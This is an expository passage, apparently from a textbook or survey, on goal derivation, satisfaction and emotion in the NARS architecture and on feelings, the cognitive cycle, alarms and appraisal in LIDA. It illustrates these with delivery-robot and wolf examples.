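Wang gives several reasons for this design. The system lacks the time and memory to store every link between goals and check those links whenever a goal comes up. A derived goal may also serve other goals, now or later. And a system with insufficient knowledge cannot reliably tell from the parent goal's state whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing. Suppose the customer at number 14 cancels while the robot is at the courtyard gate, but the robot also has a parcel for number 16, in the same courtyard. A program with a strict tree deletes the goal of entering and then has to derive it again. The NARS robot keeps the goal and goes in, but it may also go in when it has no second parcel to deliver.

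Instead of using a tree, a program could let a subgoal have several parents and delete it only when the last parent is deleted, which would handle both courtyard cases correctly. The program would have to store and update all those links, so the argument for NARS depends mostly on how much memory and computation this takes. The argument is strong for a system with tens of thousands of changing beliefs and goals that derive from one another at every step. For a delivery robot with a few dozen goals, maintaining the links would take little of either.

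### Allport's functional autonomy

The idea that a means can become an end comes from psychology. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued against colleagues who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living but still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. His longing grew out of the need to earn a living but no longer depends on it, so Allport called the remaining bond "historical, not functional".

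The sailor is an anecdote, but Allport also cites experiments. In one, a researcher put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. He repeated the treatment four days later. After a month, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. This is good evidence that a habit can outlast its cause, although Allport notes that the experiment did not establish whether the habit was permanent.

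Hahm and colleagues apply Allport's term to the derived goals of NARS, where the outward pattern is the same but the explanation differs. Allport held that an independent motive supplies its own drive. The psychologist William McDougall objected that well-practised habits such as walking should then become ever more compelling, which they do not. Allport replied that only unfinished activities become compelling in this way. A learner wants to drive for the sake of driving, while an experienced driver wants to get somewhere. Art and science hold people's interest for a lifetime because no one ever completes them. The explanation for NARS is simpler. The system does not go back and check why it adopted a derived goal, so a sailor who worked this way would return to sea on old evidence that sailing pays.

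Wang calls the more extreme outcome *goal alienation*, in which a derived goal becomes an end in itself and achieving it does nothing for the original goal or even prevents it. Allport describes a businessman who has long been financially secure but carries on with his plans until he has ruined his health and sometimes made himself poor again. Wang also sees benefits in this detachment, and argues that people enjoy art, music and games for their own sake because these activities have become detached from the purposes they once served.

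### Withdrawing the parent goal

We can use the table to trace what happens when a parent goal is removed. Suppose the system's desire to sell its car comes from four goals, wealth, space, savings and exercise, and the desire has an expectation of 0.804. Before the system acts, the user decides that it should no longer try to get rich.

A program that tracked support would subtract that goal's contribution. The desire to sell the car would fall to 1.17 units of evidence and an expectation of 0.769, below the threshold, and the system would keep the car. In NARS, the user can enter an opposing goal of equal strength, which lowers the expectation of being rich to 0.5. The system then stops pursuing wealth and derives no further goals from it, but the desire to sell the car keeps all 1.56 units of evidence, and the system sells it.

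The opposing goal does not affect the derived goal through the old belief either, because the deduction formula multiplies by the parent's frequency. A parent with frequency 0 therefore gives a derived desire with confidence 0, which means no evidence. To oppose selling the car, the system would need another belief, for example that keeping the car is a way to avoid getting rich.

The desire to sell can still weaken for other reasons. Its priority fades, and the parent goal no longer produces derivations that might restore it. If the store is full, the system may delete the goal before acting on it. Whether that happens depends on what else the system is working on, not on whether selling the car is still a good idea.

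Another goal can supply evidence against the sale. Suppose the user enters the goal of getting to work and tells the system that keeping the car will achieve it, both with the default value (1.0, 0.9). The system derives a desire to keep the car with a confidence of 0.81, which amounts to about 4.3 units of evidence against selling. Merging this with the 1.56 units in favour lowers the expectation of selling to 0.30. One well-supported objection can therefore outweigh four guesses, but only if the system derives it before selling the car.

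Evidence that the original belief was wrong has a more limited effect. Suppose the system sees a second person sell a car and stay poor, and this case has the same weight as Michael's. The belief's frequency falls to 0.5, and any goal newly derived from it has an expectation of exactly 0.5, too low to act on. *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* describes a system that makes this kind of correction routinely. Each time a prediction's condition occurs, the system adds some evidence against the prediction, and it adds a larger amount in favour if the predicted event follows.

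But NARS already holds the earlier desire, and the corrected version still rests partly on Michael's case. Because their evidence overlaps, NARS cannot merge the two. For beliefs with overlapping evidence, Wang and colleagues describe a *choice rule* that keeps the candidate with more positive and less negative evidence. If NARS applies the same rule to desires, it keeps the earlier, mistaken one. The counterexample would then stop the system from repeating the mistake but would leave the first mistake in place. It would also not affect the support from the other three goals, which never depended on getting rich.

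### Losing the first goals

The goals that users enter have no special protection. A new copy of NARS starts without any goals and receives its first ones while running. These compete with the goals derived from them, and they can fade, be outweighed by opposing evidence or drop out of a full store. Hahm and colleagues write that over a very long lifetime, the system may acquire entirely new sets of goals and may no longer desire its original ones. Their worked examples, such as a system that derives the goal of jumping over an obstacle on its way to a finish line, are too short to show how quickly this would happen.

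Wang (2012) argues in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that a system with limited resources cannot keep a complete record of how it derived its goals, and that except in highly simplified situations, nothing guarantees that the derived goals will be logically consistent with the original ones. Wang gives this as a reason to doubt that designers can make an AI safe through its original goals alone.

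In a footnote, Hahm and colleagues suggest that users could keep the first goals active by entering them again from time to time. Re-entering a goal restores its high priority and also strengthens the desire for it, because each input counts as separate evidence. Ten entries at the default value add up to 90 units of evidence in favour, enough to outweigh considerable evidence against the goal. But re-entry does not remove the goals the system has derived in the meantime, and it works only as long as someone remembers to do it.

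## Satisfaction and emotion in NARS

Goals in NARS multiply, compete and fade, so the system needs a running measure of how well it is meeting its current goals. Its designers call this measure *satisfaction* and base it on a comparison between the system's goals and its beliefs. The system's emotions are based on the same comparison, and NARS uses both satisfaction and emotion to allocate its limited processing time.

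### Satisfaction with one event and overall

Wang and colleagues define satisfaction with an event as the closeness of its truth-value to its desire-value, from 0 (completely unsatisfied) to 1 (completely satisfied). Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022), in *Operations and Goals*, give a rough formula:

satisfaction = 1 − |desire-value − truth-value|

Both values are pairs, so each must be reduced to a single number before subtracting, and the expectation is the natural choice. Suppose the delivery robot's desire for delivery has an expectation of 0.95. While the robot is sure that the parcel is still on board, its belief in delivery has an expectation of 0.05, and its satisfaction is 0.10. An unclear message that the customer has the parcel might raise the belief's expectation to 0.75 and satisfaction to 0.80.

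Values in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret because they can result from either ignorance or indifference. If the robot wants delivery but has no idea whether it has happened, the belief is 0.5 and satisfaction is 0.55. Satisfaction is also 0.55 if the robot is sure that it is raining and has no preference about rain.

NARS also keeps an overall satisfaction value, which it adjusts in every working cycle according to the satisfaction of the event it has just processed. If each cycle moves the overall value a tenth of the way towards that event's value, and the robot's overall satisfaction starts at 0.60, ten cycles in a row on the undelivered parcel lower it to about 0.27, even if the battery is full and every other parcel has arrived. Overall satisfaction therefore depends on what the system has been processing as well as on its actual situation. Wang and colleagues describe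 this value as the extent of the system's "happiness" or "pleasure". The 2022 lecture lists alertness, busyness and well-being as other overall feelings.

Objects and places can acquire desire-values too. According to *NARS as an AGI*, a set of Temple University course notes, NARS adjusts a concept's desire-value towards the system's current overall feeling each time the concept becomes active. A robot that usually crosses the park after finishing its deliveries would come to like the park by association, even though the park did nothing to help with the deliveries.

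### Feelings that NARS can reason about

NARS cannot reason about its satisfaction values directly, because they are not statements in its language. When NARS executes a *feeling operator*, the operator reads the current value and adds a statement such as "I am satisfied" to the system's experience. NARS can then use the statement like any other evidence.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two levels of emotional information in NARS. Desire-values and satisfaction values are at the "subconscious" level, where they influence processing without appearing in any statement. Statements that use emotional concepts are at the "conscious" level. The terms indicate only whether the information is available to the system's reasoning.

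The first wolf example shows how a satisfaction value becomes a statement. A user gives OpenNARS the goal of not getting hurt and tells it that running away from a close wolf prevents hurt. When the user adds that a wolf is close, the system runs, and the user reports that it did not get hurt. The feeling operator then produces the statement "I am satisfied" with the truth-value (0.65, 0.90). When the user asks how the system can be satisfied, it answers that running away when a wolf is close makes it satisfied, with the truth-value (0.59, 0.40).

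That answer has an expectation of only 0.54, barely higher than a statement with no evidence, which seems about right for evidence from one wolf. The user supplied most of the relevant facts, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but hardly tests it. It does show that NARS can link a feeling to a possible cause and store the link as a belief, which it can then use in decisions.

Emotional concepts also combine with ordinary ones. Regret, for example, combines dissatisfaction with the ideas that the event is in the past and that the system caused it. A system could also form a general concept of danger that covers wolves, ice and fast cars, and learn one pattern of behaviour for all of them.

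### Five effects on processing

Wang and colleagues list five ways the subconscious values change what NARS does. The first is that concepts with extreme desire-values get more processing time and stay in memory longer than neutral ones. If a robot gave a fast charger a high desire-value and an icy ramp a low one, it would process both concepts more often than that of a lamp post.

NARS also shifts its attention when an inference step leaves a goal relatively satisfied. The goal loses priority and the belief that helped satisfy it gains priority, so the system tends to keep useful knowledge after it has stopped working on the goal.

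In highly emotional situations, NARS lowers the confidence it requires before acting. Suppose a robot normally needs a confidence of 0.6, which takes 1.5 units of evidence. If strong emotion lowers the requirement to 0.3, 0.43 units are enough. The robot can then brake at the first glimpse of a pedestrian, but it will also brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

The fourth effect is a tendency to seek pleasure. NARS raises the priority of concepts, tasks and beliefs associated with positive overall feeling and lowers the priority of those associated with negative feeling. Wang and colleagues call this tendency a "meta-task" because it motivates the system without deriving from any particular goal. A parameter sets its strength. The tendency also gives the system a reason to improve its satisfaction in ways other than improving its situation.

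A relatively satisfied system is more likely to create new goals, while a dissatisfied one concentrates on the goals it has not yet achieved. The robot would look for a better route on a quiet afternoon, but not when three deliveries are late.

These effects can conflict. A strongly disliked thing, such as the icy ramp, gains attention because the feeling is strong but loses some because the feeling is bad. If the pleasure-seeking parameter is too high, the robot will neglect the things most likely to harm it. Wang and colleagues' examples do not measure any of the five effects, so they don't show how to set the parameter.

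### From emotional rules to built-in appraisal

In the second wolf example, by contrast, the user supplies three "innate" beliefs about fear: whatever hurts the system frightens it, whatever frightens it makes it feel fear, and it wants to run when something frightening is close. After learning that a wolf is hurting it, the system meets a wolf again, reports fear with the value (1.00, 0.29) and runs away.

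*Functionalist Emotion Model in NARS* (Li, Hammer and colleagues, 2018) made the conditions more general by basing them on desirability, belief and anticipation. In one such rule, the system feels fear if it wants an event not to happen but anticipates that it will. A second rule still connected fear to wanting to run. Both rules were sentences in the system's language, and NARS applied them by ordinary reasoning.

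Three years later, Xiang Li, who had worked on this design as Wang's doctoral student, rejected it in *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence* (Li, 2021), arguing that the emotion in these rules made no difference to what the system did. The rule for happiness produced the statement "I feel happy", which changed nothing else in the system. The rules for fear did produce an action, but a single rule from "a wolf is close" to "run" would have produced it too, without any reference to fear.

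The fear rules also raised the priority of running without linking it to the threatened goal. A frightened system therefore could not work out why it was afraid, or choose between running, hiding and fighting. A designer could add a rule for each combination of threat and response, but a system with insufficient knowledge and resources cannot rely on having a complete list.

Li's alternative builds into the program the conditions for each emotion and the changes that emotion makes to priorities. NARS still has to learn which events meet the conditions and how to respond to them. For example, an experienced hunter and an ordinary walker can have the same condition for fear but react differently to a wolf, because the hunter anticipates a catch and the walker anticipates an injury.

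This division resembles a theory of human emotion by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein. In *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind* (2009), he proposes that hardwired mechanisms monitor a person's beliefs and desires and produce a core set of emotions, including surprise. He compares these mechanisms to sense organs that register changes in those beliefs and desires.

The argument against rules is weaker on one point than Li suggests, because NARS already has a mental operation that directs attention to a chosen concept. A rule could therefore in principle connect fear to the threatened goal. Speed is the better argument for building in appraisal, because NARS would have to select that rule before applying it, and in an emergency the selection might come too late.

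An earlier emotion module had a similar delay because it searched a list of events after they had arrived, and its changes took effect only in the following cycle. In Li's architecture, appraisal takes place in two short-term buffers. One receives everything the system experiences, and the other receives the results of its own reasoning. When an event enters a buffer, NARS immediately uses its beliefs to anticipate what will follow. For example, if a wolf approaches and the system believes that close wolves cause hurt, it can anticipate hurt before main memory has selected the event. A memory or an imagined outcome can trigger an emotion in the same way.

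### The conditions for seven emotions

Li follows Lazarus's order of appraisal. NARS first checks whether an event bears on a goal. If it does not, no emotion follows. Otherwise, the emotion's valence depends on whether the system wants the event and whether it has it.

| Does the system want the event? | Does it have the event? | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | No | Negative |
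| No | Yes | Negative |
| No | No | Positive |

The valence is positive exactly when the two answers match. "Want" means that the desire's expectation is above 0.5, and "not want" means that it is below 0.5, so the system would prefer the event not to happen. The table doesn't include the strength of either value, so its result can differ from that of the satisfaction formula. For example, if the system desires an event to degree 0.6 and believes it to degree 0.4, the satisfaction is 0.8, but the valence in the table is negative.

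To get from valence to particular emotions, Li adds time and anticipation. The table below gives the conditions for an event E.

| Emotion | When the system wants E | When it wants E not to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | It anticipates E | It anticipates that E will not happen |
| Fear | It anticipates that E will not happen | It anticipates E |
| Anxiety | It is unsure whether E will happen | It is unsure whether E will happen |
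| Satisfaction | E has happened | It has confirmed that E did not happen |
| Disappointment | It anticipated E, but E did not happen | It anticipated that E would not happen, but E did |
| Sadness | E did not happen, and this is irreversible | E happened, and this is irreversible |
| Relief | It feared that E would not happen, but E did | It feared E, but E did not happen |

Li gives numerical limits for fear. The system fears that a wanted event will not occur when its anticipation of the event is below 0.45, and it fears an unwanted event when its anticipation is above 0.55. Values between the two limits presumably correspond to anxiety. Li gives no comparable test for sadness and does not explain how NARS would judge that a loss is irreversible.

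Several emotions can arise together. In Li's example, a boy on his way to buy rice stops to watch a street performance and then finds his money gone. He may be sad about the loss, angry if he suspects a thief, regretful that he stopped, and afraid of what his mother will say. NARS can have sadness and fear, but anger and regret are not among its seven built-in emotions.

NARS also cannot yet assess coping potential, as Li acknowledges. A NARS robot would therefore appraise a pedestrian in its path the same way on a dry road as on ice.

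### How hope and fear change priorities

In Li's model, emotions change how much processing a goal gets rather than triggering actions directly. Ordinary reasoning then searches for a way to act on the goal. Hope raises the priority and durability of a goal that the system expects to achieve. The formula for each uses its old value P, the strength of the desire E, the degree of anticipation A, and a time factor T.

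Li describes the calculation as an "or" operation, in which any high input is enough to make the result high. The dissertation prints the following example:

new priority = (1 − P)(1 − E)(1 − A)(1 − T)

This cannot be what Li intended, because the result gets smaller as the desire or the anticipation gets stronger. An "or" needs one minus that product:

new priority = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − E)(1 − A)(1 − T)

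Suppose the robot strongly wants to deliver a parcel (E = 0.9), thinks it probably will (A = 0.8), and has a time factor of 0.5. The last three brackets then multiply to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

| Old priority | Formula as printed | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Under the printed version, hope would make the robot almost forget the delivery. Li's program presumably used the correct version, since its goal's priority stayed higher with emotion than without it.

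The time factor also needs a correction. Li defines T as the difference between the present time and the event's anticipated time, but also writes that hope grows as the event gets closer. T must therefore be a number between 0 and 1 that rises as this difference shrinks, but the dissertation does not specify how to compute it from the difference.

Even the corrected formula can remove most of the difference in priority between goals. If the desire and the anticipation are both above 0.5, one application raises any goal's priority to more than 0.75. In the table, goals that started at 0.1 and 0.9 end up less than 0.01 apart. A robot that hopes for several deliveries would soon give them all almost the same priority, so their priorities would no longer provide a useful ranking.

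Fear has a different trigger from hope but the same effect on the goal. It uses the same "or" operation, but replaces the degree of anticipation with the gap between desire and anticipation. If the robot's desire for delivery is 0.9 and its anticipation is 0.1, the gap is 0.8. With an old priority of 0.5 and a time factor of 0.5, fear raises the goal's priority to 0.995, as hope did.

Relief is supposed to release attention once a danger has passed. Its formula multiplies the goal's old priority by the time factor and by the difference between what the system anticipated and what happened. Li writes that a bigger difference should release more attention, but under this formula it releases less. With an old priority of 0.9 and a time factor of 0.5, a difference of 0.8 lowers the priority to 0.36, while a difference of 0.2 lowers it to 0.09.

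### The aircraft game

Li tested the emotions in a simple shooting game by Boyang Xu. The system controls an aircraft that can move left, move right, stop or fire, and must shoot down enemy aircraft before they pass the bottom of the screen. Every 250 milliseconds, it receives each enemy's position as left, right or in front. Its only goal is to be "good", a state that follows from destroying an enemy.

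Each game began with 200 steps of random actions, from which NARS formed beliefs about which actions worked. Some of these beliefs were wrong. For instance, if the aircraft moved right while a bullet happened to hit an enemy on the left, NARS might conclude that moving right deals with enemies on the left. When such a belief had the highest expectation, the aircraft could get stuck at one side of the screen.

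Disappointment corrected these mistakes. Whenever the system anticipated a success that did not come, it added negative evidence to the belief that had produced the anticipation. In one test, NARS at first preferred to stop when an enemy was on the left, and later learned to move left. This kind of learning is useful but does not obviously require an emotion, since OpenNARS for Applications routinely makes the same kind of correction.

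To test hope and fear, Li stopped reminding the system of its goal after the training period and sent it only enemy positions, about 800 readings in 200 seconds. The dissertation compares the scores after 200 seconds with and without emotion and reports better performance with emotion, but the text does not state the size of the difference. It also reports that NARS selected the goal concept at least twice as often with emotion. Without emotion, the goal was usually too weak to make the aircraft act, so it stayed in one place and had little chance to correct its wrong beliefs.

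Li writes that these results held "in most cases", which implies several runs, but does not report how many there were or how much they varied. Each game starts with random actions, so a lucky set of early beliefs could affect the score considerably. Li also does not specify whether the version without emotion lacked disappointment. If it did, slower correction of mistakes could explain part of the difference.

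A more basic problem with the comparison is that hope and fear helped by keeping a single goal's priority high, which a plain boost would probably have done too. Any mechanism that raised the goal's priority from 0.4 to 0.8 would have about doubled its selections. A designer could set a higher minimum priority for the goal, or a user could remind the system by entering the goal repeatedly. Li's other test procedure did send such reminders, and Li describes emotion as a replacement for them.

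A fair test would need a third version of the system, with a boost of the same average size that did not depend on the system's appraisals. It would also need more than one goal, because appraisal should help a system recognise which goal needs attention now, and a player with one goal never faces that choice. The program also included anxiety, relief and sadness, but Li reports that they played no significant part because the game was too simple.

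The experiment also showed that when the goal's priority was very high, the system sometimes repeated a wrong move so persistently that the aircraft returned to the edge of the screen despite outside input meant to steer it away. Li's solution was to apply the boost only when the goal's priority had fallen below a set level, though Li is not sure that this is the right remedy. This change makes the mechanism even more like a plain minimum priority.

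### Are these states emotions?

One objection is that NARS has emotions in name only. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) warns that attributing humanlike affect to a system that feels nothing is a category error, and instead describes current AI as having "emotion-related competencies". NARS is open to this objection because it uses "happiness" for a running total of small differences between numbers and "disappointment" for a correction to a failed prediction.

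*Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the debate, also reports that critics consider artificial emotion an illusion that can mislead users. That criticism mostly concerns machines that display emotions to people. Li's design uses emotion to manage the system's own processing, so a user who saw only the aircraft would have no reason to think it was hopeful or afraid.

Functionalists hold that a state counts as fear because of what causes it and what it does, regardless of what the system is made of. Reisenzein et al. (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, start from this view when they explain what it means for an artificial agent to have emotions. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) treats emotions as control processes that bias memory retrieval, evaluation and the choice of action when resources are limited. Hope and fear in NARS fit this definition because they respond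 to the system's prospects and redirect its processing.

A functionalist can still set a higher standard. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) asks whether a system interprets situations in context and then reorganises its processing in response, and it finds mixed evidence of both in Claude, Anthropic's language model. This standard does not require a face, a racing heart or even conscious feeling. NARS does fairly well on interpretation, since the same wolf can cause fear or hope depending on the system's goals and beliefs. There is little evidence that it reorganises its processing. In the aircraft game, hope and fear raised the priority of one goal, whereas human fear changes perception, memory and judgement at once. A working system that combined the five effects Wang and colleagues list would come closer to this.

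None of this settles whether NARS feels anything. Functionalists about conscious experience might say that a sufficiently complete set of functions would be enough for feeling, while their opponents would say that even a perfect copy of the functions could lack it. Wang, Hammer and Johansson predict that general-purpose AI systems will be "emotional and conscious", though not exactly like humans. The formulas in NARS support only the functional part of that prediction.

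Designers also disagree over whether a machine needs emotions at all. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought humanlike emotional structures were possible but unnecessary for useful intelligent behaviour. Wang, Talanov and Hammer (2016) argue in *The emotional mechanisms in NARS* that a general-purpose system with insufficient knowledge and resources must have emotion, and Li concludes that the experiments support this. Such a system does need a quick way to judge what matters to its goals, and McCarthy might not have disagreed with them if they count any such judgement as emotion. But the aircraft game does not show that a system needs emotion in a sense closer to Li's seven states.

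Stronger evidence that such mechanisms are necessary would come from systems that developed them without copying people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that the emotion-like states in language models might be an example, because general intelligence may require something like them. It also allows that the models may simply reflect patterns in their training data. NARS did not learn its emotions from human text, but it is not an independent case either, because Li took the conditions for them from human psychology.

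## Feelings as the source of motivation in LIDA

Emotion in NARS adjusts the priority of goals that the system already has, whereas LIDA starts without goals. According to Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), LIDA has no built-in drives or specific motivators and is motivated by artificial feelings and emotions instead. If LIDA controlled the delivery robot, a low battery would motivate it by causing something like hunger, and the sight of a pedestrian in the road would motivate it by causing fear.

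*Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) presents a motivational system built on this idea. Its mechanisms, ordered from fast and simple to slow and complex, are alarms, appraisal, appetence and aversion (attraction and avoidance), and deliberation and planning. All operate within LIDA's cognitive cycle, which follows Baars's theory of consciousness.

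### Global workspace theory

The brain does many things at once, but a person is conscious of very little at any moment. According to Baars, this is because the brain's specialised processes mostly work separately and unconsciously, and only the content that the global workspace broadcasts becomes conscious. He compares this to a dark theatre where a spotlight lights one spot on the stage.

The broadcast lets processes cooperate without direct connections between them. The process that controls a car's brakes can't recognise a pedestrian, but it can respond when another process does, even if that process has no information about brakes. Linking every pair among 50 such processes would take 1,225 connections, while linking each one to a shared workspace takes only 50.

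In LIDA, attention is the process of bringing content to consciousness. "Consciousness" here is a functional term for information that the system has broadcast and can use to learn and to choose actions, with no claim about subjective experience. If Baars were wrong about the brain, the engineering case for a shared workspace would still hold, but the claim that LIDA describes human minds would not.

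### The cognitive cycle

In their 2016 tutorial, Franklin and colleagues describe a mind as a control structure that repeatedly decides what to do next. Each decision takes one cognitive cycle, which has three phases.

The cycle begins with *perception and understanding*. Sensory memory holds incoming signals for tens of milliseconds while simple detectors pick out features. These features activate *perceptual associative memory*, a network whose nodes represent objects, events, categories and feelings. Each node has a base-level activation, which reflects its past usefulness, and a current activation, which reflects its relevance to the present situation. If a node's total activation exceeds a threshold, LIDA copies the node into the *current situational model*.

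This model is LIDA's picture of what is going on. Its contents cue the long-term memories, and whatever those return can cue further memories. Structure-building codelets add new links and nodes, such as a causal link between two events. The model can also contain memories, plans and imagined events, which are marked as not real. Contents fade within tens of seconds unless renewed.

In the *attention* phase, other codelets search the situational model for content of a particular kind and form it into coalitions. LIDA then broadcasts the content of the coalition with the highest activation to nearly every module.

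The last phase is *action and learning*. Procedural memory, which stores what to do and when, supplies behaviours that suit the broadcast. The action selection module picks one, and another module turns it into movements. Meanwhile, each memory learns the part of the broadcast that fits its format. Franklin and colleagues hold that significant learning always requires consciousness, and attribute apparent subliminal learning to short-lived priming. LIDA therefore learns a little from every broadcast, and most of what it learns soon decays.

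The tutorial estimates that a cycle takes 200 to 500 milliseconds in humans, while the 2014 paper gives 200 to 300. Cycles can overlap, so a person may complete five to ten per second. Overlap allows more decisions per second but does not make any single reaction faster. If a cycle takes 300 milliseconds, a pedestrian who appears at the start of one cannot affect the robot's choice of action until about 300 milliseconds later.

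### Feelings, emotions and valence

LIDA's feelings include hunger, thirst, pain, tiredness and being too hot or too cold. Emotions are feelings with cognitive content, such as fear, anger, guilt and envy. Guilt, for example, requires something to feel guilty about, while hunger can occur without any thought about the world. In the robot, the discomfort of a low battery would be a plain feeling, and fear of hitting the pedestrian would be an emotion.

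The tutorial describes hunger and thirst as drives and counts them among the feelings. This is compatible with the claim that LIDA has no built-in drives, because that claim is about the architecture, and the designer of each agent has to give it feelings that suit its body and job. For the delivery robot, these might include discomfort at low charge, pain on impact and pleasure on handing over a parcel.

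Feelings are nodes in perceptual associative memory, so they can become active, spread activation along links and enter the situational model like any other node. They also have valence, which can be pictured simply as a fixed sign for each feeling multiplied by the node's current activation. Fear with an activation of 0.8 would then have a valence of −0.8, and pleasure with an activation of 0.5 a valence of +0.5. The valence of discomfort at low charge would be near zero when the battery is full and would become more negative as the battery empties.

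Feelings make very different needs comparable in LIDA. According to *Motivations, Values and Emotions* (Franklin and Ramamurthy, 2006), motivations prime actions, values choose between motivations, and emotions provide a common currency for values. Wang and Hammer had objected to decision theory on the grounds that some goals have no common measure. LIDA provides one, because a late parcel, an empty battery and a possible collision all affect the same competition through their activations. The strength of a feeling can also reflect the size of a harm, which a desire-value in NARS does not represent separately.

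But salience depends on more than value. Franklin and colleagues count importance and urgency among the things that make content salient, but also loudness, brightness and movement. A harmless car horn might therefore win attention over a silent patch of ice. This bias is sensible for an animal, since sudden noises often mean danger, but the content that wins is not always what matters most to the agent's needs.

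Feelings also affect how much LIDA learns. Franklin and colleagues describe the effect as an inverted U, in which moderate feeling produces the fastest learning and very weak or very strong feeling slows it down. For illustration, suppose the learning rate is 0.8a(1 − a), where a is the strength of the feeling. The rate is 0.2 for a feeling of 0.5 but only 0.072 for a feeling of 0.9. If the robot adjusts its opinion of a place by the learning rate times the valence of what happened there, a moderate shock of −0.5 lowers that opinion by 0.10, while a severe shock of −0.9 lowers it by only about 0.065, so the robot would learn to avoid the less dangerous place first.

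The tutorial cites a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who used electric shocks to train mice to choose between two boxes. The mice learned difficult discriminations best with moderate shocks but learned the easiest one faster when the shocks were stronger. A robot's designer might therefore want the inverted U for complicated lessons and a steadily rising curve for simple ones, such as staying off a steep ramp.

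### The pedestrian in one cycle

Suppose the robot is travelling at two metres per second when a pedestrian steps out four metres ahead. The battery is at 15 per cent and the parcel is due at three. The numbers are illustrative.

The camera detects a moving upright shape, which gives the "pedestrian" node a current activation of 0.8. Its base-level activation is 0.6. If the total activation is the average of the two, it is 0.7, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so LIDA copies the node into the situational model. LIDA does not copy a lamp post node with a total of 0.35. The pedestrian cues the memory of a near miss last week, and a structure-building codelet adds an imagined collision. Another codelet links the collision to the "fear" node, which raises the activation of the whole structure from 0.5 to 0.9.

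Attention codelets now form three coalitions. According to Franklin and colleagues, a coalition's activation depends on the activation of its contents, the base-level activation of the codelet that formed it, how well the contents match what the codelet searches for, and how recently a very strong coalition won. We can ignore the last factor for now and multiply the other three. The table also shows what would happen to the pedestrian coalition without fear.

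| Coalition | Contents | Codelet | Match | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, with fear | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Pedestrian, without fear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Low battery | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Parcel due at three | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

With fear, the pedestrian wins easily. Without it, the robot would attend to its battery while driving towards a person.

LIDA broadcasts the pedestrian, the imagined collision and the fear together. Procedural memory supplies braking, swerving and sounding a horn as possible actions, and action selection selects braking. The robot has travelled 0.6 metres in the 300 milliseconds since the pedestrian appeared. If it brakes at four metres per second squared, it needs another half metre to stop, so it stops almost three metres short of the pedestrian.

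The same broadcast lets the robot's memories record the event, and the attention codelet that formed the winning coalition gains some base-level activation. Selecting an action usually also creates an *expectation codelet*, which searches for the action's result. If the robot fails to slow down, this codelet can bring the failure to attention in a later cycle.

The table leaves out the *refractory period*, which can matter. After an especially strong coalition wins, all the attention codelets enter this period and give new coalitions less activation. Suppose a loud bang has just won and cut every new coalition to 60 per cent of its normal strength. The pedestrian's 0.72 becomes 0.43, which still beats the battery's 0.25. But the competition runs only when triggered. Franklin and colleagues experimented with four triggers, one of which is the arrival of a coalition above a set threshold. With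 a threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian would not set off this trigger, and the broadcast would have to wait for another one.

### Alarms

A full cycle can take too long. If the pedestrian had stepped out only one metre ahead, the robot would have needed 1.1 metres to stop, travelling 0.6 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking. An *alarm* triggers an action from perception without waiting for the competition for attention. If the alarm had taken 100 milliseconds, the robot would have travelled 0.2 metres before braking and stopped after 0.7 metres in total.

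A hiker may similarly jump back from a curved stick before becoming aware of seeing anything, and only afterwards recognise that it was not a snake. Alarms also appear in the work of Aaron Sloman, whose framework for the mind is one of the theories LIDA builds on.

The alarm is fast because it skips the steps that put an event in context, so the robot might brake hard for a plastic bag, or brake on ice when steering would have been safer. In Franklin and colleagues' account, learning requires a broadcast, so the system learns nothing significant from an alarm alone. The robot can learn from its emergency stop only if the event wins the competition for attention afterwards.

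Alarms are the part of the design closest to Simon's interrupt. They also let a designer make a safety response independent of what else the agent is attending to. The designer still has to identify the dangers in advance, so alarms suit a short list of familiar emergencies.

### Appraisal

With more time, LIDA can assess what an event means. *Appraisal codelets*, a type of structure-building codelet, link an emotion to something in the situational model. They use factors such as the event's relevance, its implications and the agent's ability to cope, in line with Scherer's theory.

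Because coping potential is one of these factors, LIDA can in principle respond differently to the same pedestrian on a dry road and on ice, which NARS cannot yet do. However, the codelet has to connect the shine on the road with ice, and ice with poor braking, before it can lower its estimate of the robot's ability to cope, and general psychological theory does not supply that knowledge.

Several codelets can work on one event at the same time. One might link the pedestrian to fear of a collision, while another recognises the pedestrian as the customer and links them to joy at an early delivery. Both structures can enter the situational model, and competition for attention determines which affects the robot's next action.

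The way codelets learn could make the robot resemble an anxious person. A structure-building codelet gains base-level activation whenever the system broadcasts a structure that the codelet built, and this raises the activation of the structures it builds later. The rule strengthens a codelet for winning attention, whether or not its appraisal was right. A codelet that appraises every doorway as dangerous could therefore win often, gain activation and win even more often. Expectation codelets provide some correction, because they can bring to attention the fact that nobody came out of the doorway. The robot may then learn that doorways are usually safe, but this does not directly reduce the first codelet's activation.

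### Appetence and aversion

Alarms and appraisals deal with events that are happening or about to happen. To recharge before its battery runs out, the robot also has to be drawn to things that have been good for it and avoid things that have been bad. McCall and colleagues call these tendencies *appetence* and *aversion*.

LIDA uses *incentive salience*, a measure of how strongly the prospect of something attracts or repels the agent. Some nodes in perceptual associative memory have a base-level incentive salience in addition to their ordinary activation, so a learned attraction can outlast the situation that produced it.

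The motivational system includes two forms of reinforcement learning. *Model-free* learning stores a value for a cue and adjusts it after each experience. A standard rule of this type is

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

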